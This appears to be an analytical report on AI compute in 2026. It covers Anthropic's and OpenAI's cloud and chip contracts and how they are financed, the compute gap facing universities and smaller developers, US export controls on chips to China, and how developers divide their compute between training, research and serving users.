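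GPU rents rose for much of 2026. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year contracts for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice the original price. B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

TradingCenter's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 then dropped 10% in November. Elon Musk said prices fell for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and for work that does not need a fast network, while large, well-connected clusters were getting more expensive. His company SpaceX rents out such clusters, which gives him a reason to say this. If he is right, chips were becoming easier to get for small jobs but harder to get for large training runs.

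### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, partly in large-scale cloud compute. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so part of the money went back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

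OpenAI's deal with Microsoft gave it far more compute than it could have afforded alone, but OpenAI could then grow only as fast as Microsoft was able and willing to build. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other suppliers only if Microsoft declined to provide what it needed. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

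Early on, Anthropic relied on two suppliers, Amazon and Google. In 2023 they agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic had to describe its contracts in unusual detail because it was selling shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market debut. Trading began on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

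Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts in the October version. Anthropic later disclosed a higher minimum for Google, reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and changes to the Microsoft and Lambda contracts, reported by TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. With those changes, the contracts are as follows:

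| Supplier | Chips | Sum | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
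| Amazon | Includes Amazon's Trainium | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $47.2–49.2 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only after a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Yes, for $34.9 billion of it |
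| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

TPUs are Google's own accelerators, which the chip company Broadcom supplies. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it leaves the chips idle.

The SpaceX contract is the most flexible and has the largest monthly bill. SpaceX now owns Musk's AI company xAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its first Colossus data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs. After several extensions, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered everything.

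Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total compute bill. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. The extra cost contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

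SpaceX can also end the agreement. If it gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would lose part of the capacity by early April, before much of the planned replacement is ready. In late 2026, however, Anthropic seemed to be the one cutting back. Sen cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s and that SpaceX was offering them to others at around $5 an hour. A week earlier, Musk had said that Anthropic would probably keep renting and might want another 10 GW.

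Anthropic is also arranging more of its capacity itself, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases data centre space early and chips later, when it knows better how many it needs and which kind. Other companies own the property. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

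Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic must pay even if it does not use the capacity, and its fuel costs are uncapped. These terms help the owner of a gas plant borrow, but they leave Anthropic paying for power long after it has returned its current chips.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from about $540 billion to $900 billion, largely because they include different contracts:

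- **$542–567 billion.** Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds $417 billion of signed deals to the estimated $125–150 billion for TPUs in 2028–2031. She gives the rent on leased chips separately, as $125.2 billion. Tom's Hardware gives $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, and the difference is close to the size of an earlier TPU lease, which may explain it.
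- **About $800 billion.** Tom's Hardware adds up all the contracts named in the October prospectus and gets $782–807 billion. This sum mixes minimum payments, estimates and ceilings. It includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, although either company can end that deal in 2027.
- **$895.4 billion.** Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in on 2 November. The figure covers purchases and leases through 2045, including some that it does not describe individually. The amendment of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports.

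Anthropic may not spend the full amount. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or comes from contracts that can already be cancelled. The other $682 billion is firmer. Only $70.7 billion of the latest total is due in the year to September 2027.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to establish because it has not published a prospectus. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. The main cloud contracts with known prices came to about $610 billion, less than half of that: $250 billion for Microsoft, a reported $300 billion for Oracle, $38 billion for Amazon and up to $22.4 billion for the neocloud CoreWeave. OpenAI also had less firm plans to install chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending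 on compute by 2030.

These figures do not show which company will have more compute, because Altman's covers eight years and includes loosely defined plans, while Anthropic's runs to 2045 and includes data centres and power. Anthropic's total deserves more trust than Altman's public estimate because the company can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors.

### Buying ahead of demand

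Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It orders most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and admits that it has underestimated its needs before.

Patience, a technology analyst, cites a Futurum survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits may reflect the plan a customer chose rather than a lack of chips, but Claude's higher figure fits Anthropic's account.

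A developer that buys too little compute risks losing customers to a rival. When Anthropic limited usage at busy times, OpenAI said it would double the usage it allowed, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. A developer that buys too much may be unable to pay for it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little notice.

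Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated sums would cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity is available. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. That would cover the four contracts other than SpaceX's, which would cost about $66 billion a year, but leave little for everything else.

The Indian Express reports that the shortage has also led Anthropic to consider smaller sites, first of 200 MW and then of as little as 50 MW, because they would be ready sooner. At Colossus 2's 650 watts per H100-equivalent, 50 MW would support about 77,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of Colossus 2's total. Such a site could serve many users, but it would contribute to a large training run only if the developer linked it to others.

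Anthropic's largest suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also compete with it by developing their own AI products. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could give their own products priority when compute is scarce, and that they may learn about its business from the capacity it orders. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. This gives Anthropic some protection, because a supplier that refused it compute would hurt its own investment and lose a large customer.

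Using several suppliers also reduces dependence on any one of them, but moving between them takes work. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and says it spent years building the software that assigns jobs to them.

### How a supplier backs a loan

Anthropic could not have paid for all these chips out of its own revenue. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres. Outside investors have since lent nearly all of that amount. A $34.5 billion lease of TPUs is one example of this financing.

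Anthropic first agreed to lease the TPUs for five years. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo. It uses the loans to buy the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

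The lenders' main worry is that Anthropic might stop paying. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, therefore guarantees most of the debt:

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the equipment. The senior lenders get the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they have, reportedly up to $29 billion. The junior lenders get only what is left of the proceeds.

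If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would get the $15 billion and Broadcom would owe them another $15 billion. The junior lenders would recover nothing. If the equipment sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion.

The guarantee lowers Anthropic's costs by at most $660 million a year on the A2 part of the loan. That is how much more the A2 debt would cost at the junior debt's 8.5% rate while the full amount was outstanding. Some of the saving comes from repayment order, because A2 lenders accept a lower rate in return for being repaid first.

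The developers of data centers that serve Anthropic borrow in a similar way. They took out $15.2 billion of loans to build five sites, which they lease to Fluidstack, a neocloud that supplies Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. One of the developers, the former cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf, still pays 7.75% interest on the debt for its Lake Mariner site.

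A second Broadcom deal, worth $63 billion, followed in October 2026 with a weaker guarantee. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the sale price of the equipment, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

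Anthropic can also cover some of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, which Broadcom can convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions.

These arrangements move the risk from lenders to suppliers. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a major customer and could lose money on its guarantees and the notes. The equipment might be hard to rent out again. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that this risk is higher for TPUs than for Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. A default by Anthropic would remove one of those customers.

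### Whether finance is the limit

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors had put together much of Anthropic's debt before its revenue surged, and they lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom. Events since then mostly support this conclusion for Anthropic. It arranged the $63 billion lease, sold its shares above the expected price range and raised another $26 billion in a private sale to business partners. At the end of September, before the offering, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit.

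Neoclouds were having a much harder time. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15% in November, according to Patience, compared with 8.5% on Anthropic's junior debt. Nvidia said it would support neoclouds selectively, and only once they had their own financing and working capacity. Nscale had not yet found the money for its contract with Anthropic. Lambda missed a deadline to lease a building, so either Lambda or Anthropic can now cancel $34.9 billion of their contract, though Anthropic says it does not currently intend to.

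Musk went further, writing in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. But he competes with neoclouds for customers, and the $63 billion lease, announced the next day, shows that lenders would still fund AI equipment backed by a strong guarantor.

If a neocloud runs into trouble and cannot deliver promised chips, Anthropic can be left short of compute. The Nscale contract and the part of the Lambda contract that either side can cancel are together worth up to $79.5 billion, about 9% of Anthropic's commitments. Losing both would not stop its expansion, but replacements could take a year or more to arrange, and in the meantime it might have to pay more for short-term compute.

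Smaller developers are more exposed because they have neither Anthropic's cash nor its appeal to suppliers. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for the largest developers as long as companies such as Google and Broadcom are willing to back their debts. Google's ability to guarantee other companies' loans is also limited, since capital spending by Alphabet and its peers was already set to exceed their cash from operations.

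## Training with little compute: universities, start-ups and countries under export controls

Most organisations that train AI models have no Google or Broadcom to back their debts, and they have far less compute than the leading developers. The run-size identity shows how much different groups could train in 90 days, assuming 40% utilisation and chips that never stop:

| Who | Chips | Training compute | Model size under the Chinchilla rule |
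|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 8 A100s | 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 billion parameters |
| Start-up with $6 million to spend | 1,000 rented H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 billion |
| Project on a public supercomputer | 4,096 GH200s | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 330 billion |
| Leading developer | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 trillion |

The start-up pays $2.74 per chip-hour, the October 2026 price. The public project has as many chips as the Swiss model Apertus used at its peak. Nvidia's GH200 combines a GPU of the H100's generation with a conventional processor. The last row is an upper limit because it is calculated as if a single training run used all of Colossus 2.

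The leading developer's run is about 600,000 times as large as the university's. The public project would need almost ten years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, and the university group would need about 16,000 years.

### The compute divide in research

Many academics have less computing power than the table assumes. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks at the better-equipped institutions. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% could not run one job across several servers. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and made up of volunteers recruited through social media and word of mouth.

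Universities mostly buy their hardware. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how fast such hardware can train well-known models. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With the best settings, four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days instead of 192. With default settings, they would need 41 days. Some of the gain came from saving memory, which allowed larger batches. Eight A100s could train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters in 77 days.

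Academics used to train many of the largest models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among models in the top quarter for compute at the time, academic labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced 81%.

The gap between industry and academia is much smaller in ordinary research. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Most papers describe modest experiments, so this average is a poor guide to the gap in the largest training runs.

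Many academics now study models that companies have already trained. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT, a language model released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics will have less influence over how developers build large models and be less able to check companies' claims about them.

The term "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, who tried to establish what caused the change. They examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and researchers unexpectedly began to need far more compute. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences outside AI to estimate who would have published at AI conferences without this shock. The differences from that estimate, in papers per AI conference per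 year, were:

| Group | Difference |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Ahmed and Wahed's study is good evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Companies also had large private datasets and hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The study's case for compute in particular rests on the wording of the papers, which shows that large companies published more on deep learning. The study could also exaggerate the effect, because a company that moved its researchers from other fields into AI would publish less at the conferences in those fields used for comparison.

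### Which countries host AI compute

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Tom's Hardware cites.

Researchers at Oxford and other universities have studied where cloud companies keep their AI chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins' *Compute North vs. Compute South* distinguishes countries whose clouds have chips advanced enough for training from those whose chips are suited mainly to running finished models. Many other countries had neither kind. Their later paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), also examines which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. Deloitte quotes their finding that only 34 countries host any public AI compute and only 24 have access to training-level compute.

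A country does not necessarily control the data centres within its borders. Most of these countries rely on a few foreign cloud companies, and nearly all the chips come from one manufacturer, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. But the counts cover public clouds, so they can miss government supercomputers and companies' private clusters.

### Public computing programmes

Several governments offer compute to researchers and small companies. The governments' largest machines could train a substantial model, but many users normally share each one.

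The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers in the United States time on existing public supercomputers and on cloud services that companies contribute. Its capacity is spread over many systems, so a project cannot combine it all into one training run.

Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the UK's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 GH200 chips. A training run using all of them could reach 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but researchers and small companies across the country compete for time on the machine.

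JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that belongs to the EU's EuroHPC programme, has about 24,000 GH200 chips and could perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. European start-ups and other small companies can get free computing time through EuroHPC's "AI factories". When the scheme opened in 2025, its fast-track route offered up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and larger requests needed a fuller review. That is about two hours on all of JUPITER. At 40% utilisation, it provides 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model with 24 billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule or to fine-tune a larger one.

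A government can support a much bigger run if it gives one project a large share of a machine, as Switzerland did for Apertus. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. This is far more than a normal university could manage, but only about 1/80 of the estimate for Grok 4.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend using public compute for research that companies neglect, such as testing models' safety and working out how they reach their answers. Researchers can do much of this work on existing open models, so it suits the public programmes' capacity better than trying to match the leading developers.

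### What the export controls cover

China is the best available test of whether denying a country chips stops it from building competitive models. It has skilled developers, plenty of electricity and large technology companies, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

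In January 2026, the United States relaxed its policy on exporting older chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials consider requests case by case, instead of refusing almost all of them, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 TB a second. The H200 falls within these limits, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not. For each chip, a manufacturer can send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

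The change has made little difference so far because China has effectively blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers. The two governments' conditions also conflict. Tom's Hardware reports that US regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because it was a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment restrictions.

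A US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of such companies. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

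At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could complete a run of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A developer could not stay under the threshold by using 750 at each of several sites, because it applies to linked data centres as a group. Sites that exchange updates to train one model would probably count as linked, but separate sites serving users might not, so the rule is likely to restrict large training runs more than inference.

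### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute differ widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one made by counting chips and the other by working back from the needs of Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the researchers were confident of this only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates 4.6 million for 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

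Much of this supply comes through channels that the United States is trying to close. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Before the November rule, IFP expected China's remote capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

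Domestic chips could replace some of the lost supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment, estimated how much power the site could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips it probably contained. It estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

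Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, although its figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 implies about 5%. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 650 at Colossus 2. China can supply the extra electricity, so the main limit on sites like this is the shortage of chips.

Horinger is still large enough for a large training run. If all its chips could work together at 40% utilisation, they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Reaching that utilisation would be difficult. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

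DeepSeek seems to share that preference. According to TechNode (2026), it plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Based on Epoch AI's projections for Horinger, these would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

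Memory limits how fast Huawei can expand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, so its total computing output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. The bank UBS expects domestic suppliers to provide nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Because this is a share of the processors China obtains, it could be that high even if China had far too few.

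### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example used to argue that efficiency can make up for scarce chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

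The number of GPU hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Completing that run in the reported time requires 33% utilisation, which is normal. Meta had used about twelve times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier, yet V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests.

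The cost is much less informative, because it covers only the official training run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of a new H100, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

Training V3 would take about four months on 750 H100s at 40% utilisation, so a Chinese company could still do it abroad without exceeding the new threshold. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 on the same chips would take more than 50 years.

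DeepSeek's efficiency gains do not necessarily help China catch up, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers can use them with many more chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

IFP estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that this advantage should produce a lag of about 13 months. IFP attributes most of the difference between the two figures to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

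The 13-month figure is consistent with Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms, which together amount to a factor of 15 a year, so a 16-fold advantage equals about a year of progress. The share that IFP attributes to distillation is harder to check, because developers rarely disclose such training and China has rejected American accusations that its companies do it aggressively.

Other comparisons make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller or larger. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese one scored 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Some analyses report a gap of 2.7%, which comes from dividing the ratings and has no useful meaning. Harder tasks can show larger differences.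 A joint US and British assessment found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

The lag also matters to universities and start-ups, because Chinese companies produce many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. A group without the compute to train such a model can fine-tune one with a few GPUs, but it then depends on the developer to keep releasing new models.

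### Do the controls bind?

With about a sixteenth of the training compute, Chinese developers have produced models that compete with American ones from half a year earlier. This small lag supports the view that efficiency makes up for missing hardware. If a model half a year behind is good enough for most users or for a military purpose, the export controls have not denied China much.

But the lag does not show what Chinese developers could do if the controls worked fully. They had access to smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and if IFP is right, distillation let them benefit from American companies' compute. A developer that relies on distillation also needs someone else to train the stronger model first, so it can follow closely but not take the lead.

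Chinese companies describe the shortage as serious. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said it will slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that his company's lack of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both have an interest in blaming delays on the shortage, but admitting it to investors also risks weakening confidence in their companies.

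The evidence suggests that export controls slow Chinese developers but do not stop them from building strong models. The new rule should have a larger effect than earlier ones if the United States can enforce it, although middlemen may still lease capacity abroad. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so any slowdown should appear first at smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are not profitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money.

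## How developers divide their compute and get more from it

A developer has much more compute than it uses to train any one model. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about eleven times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But OpenAI could not use them all for one training run, because it also had to serve around a billion users and test ideas before using them in training.

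Most of that testing consists of experiments. Researchers generate synthetic data, train small models to compare methods, and sometimes train large models that the company never releases. The final training run, which includes pre-training and reinforcement learning, produces the model that customers use. The company then runs this model for customers and for its own staff, who increasingly use it to write code and do research.

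### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Final training runs can be a small part of a developer's compute spending, as OpenAI's 2024 budget shows. Epoch AI reconstructed that budget from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

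| Use | Estimated spending in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion |

Most of the spending on final runs probably went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $480 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. The total for final runs is therefore very rough, but even twice that amount would be only a fifth of the research and development budget. The figures also rely on OpenAI's projections for the last quarter and leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

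Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that both companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million of R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% if that model family is excluded.

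These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers need time between jobs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

If most of the cost is in finding out what works, a competitor can save a lot of money by copying the results. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction is right.

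### Anthropic's spending in 2026

By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Anthropic's share prospectus gives newer and more reliable totals, though not a full breakdown. It shows $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated how the rest divides:

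| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute spent on paying customers fell from 44% to 27%, although revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic says it runs its compute as a single pool for all purposes and does not explain how it divides that pool. Customers wanted more than the company could supply, so the low share reflects its choices and the shortage as well as any gains in efficiency.

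The table may also understate how much compute Claude's customers use. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including the chips used for this would have added about 25% to Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If the same was true in 2026 and the prospectus leaves those chips out, paying and free users together accounted for about 47% of the larger total, rather than 34%.

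The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic then spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That was more than in the whole first half, partly because its short-term compute was expensive. It was also more than half of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

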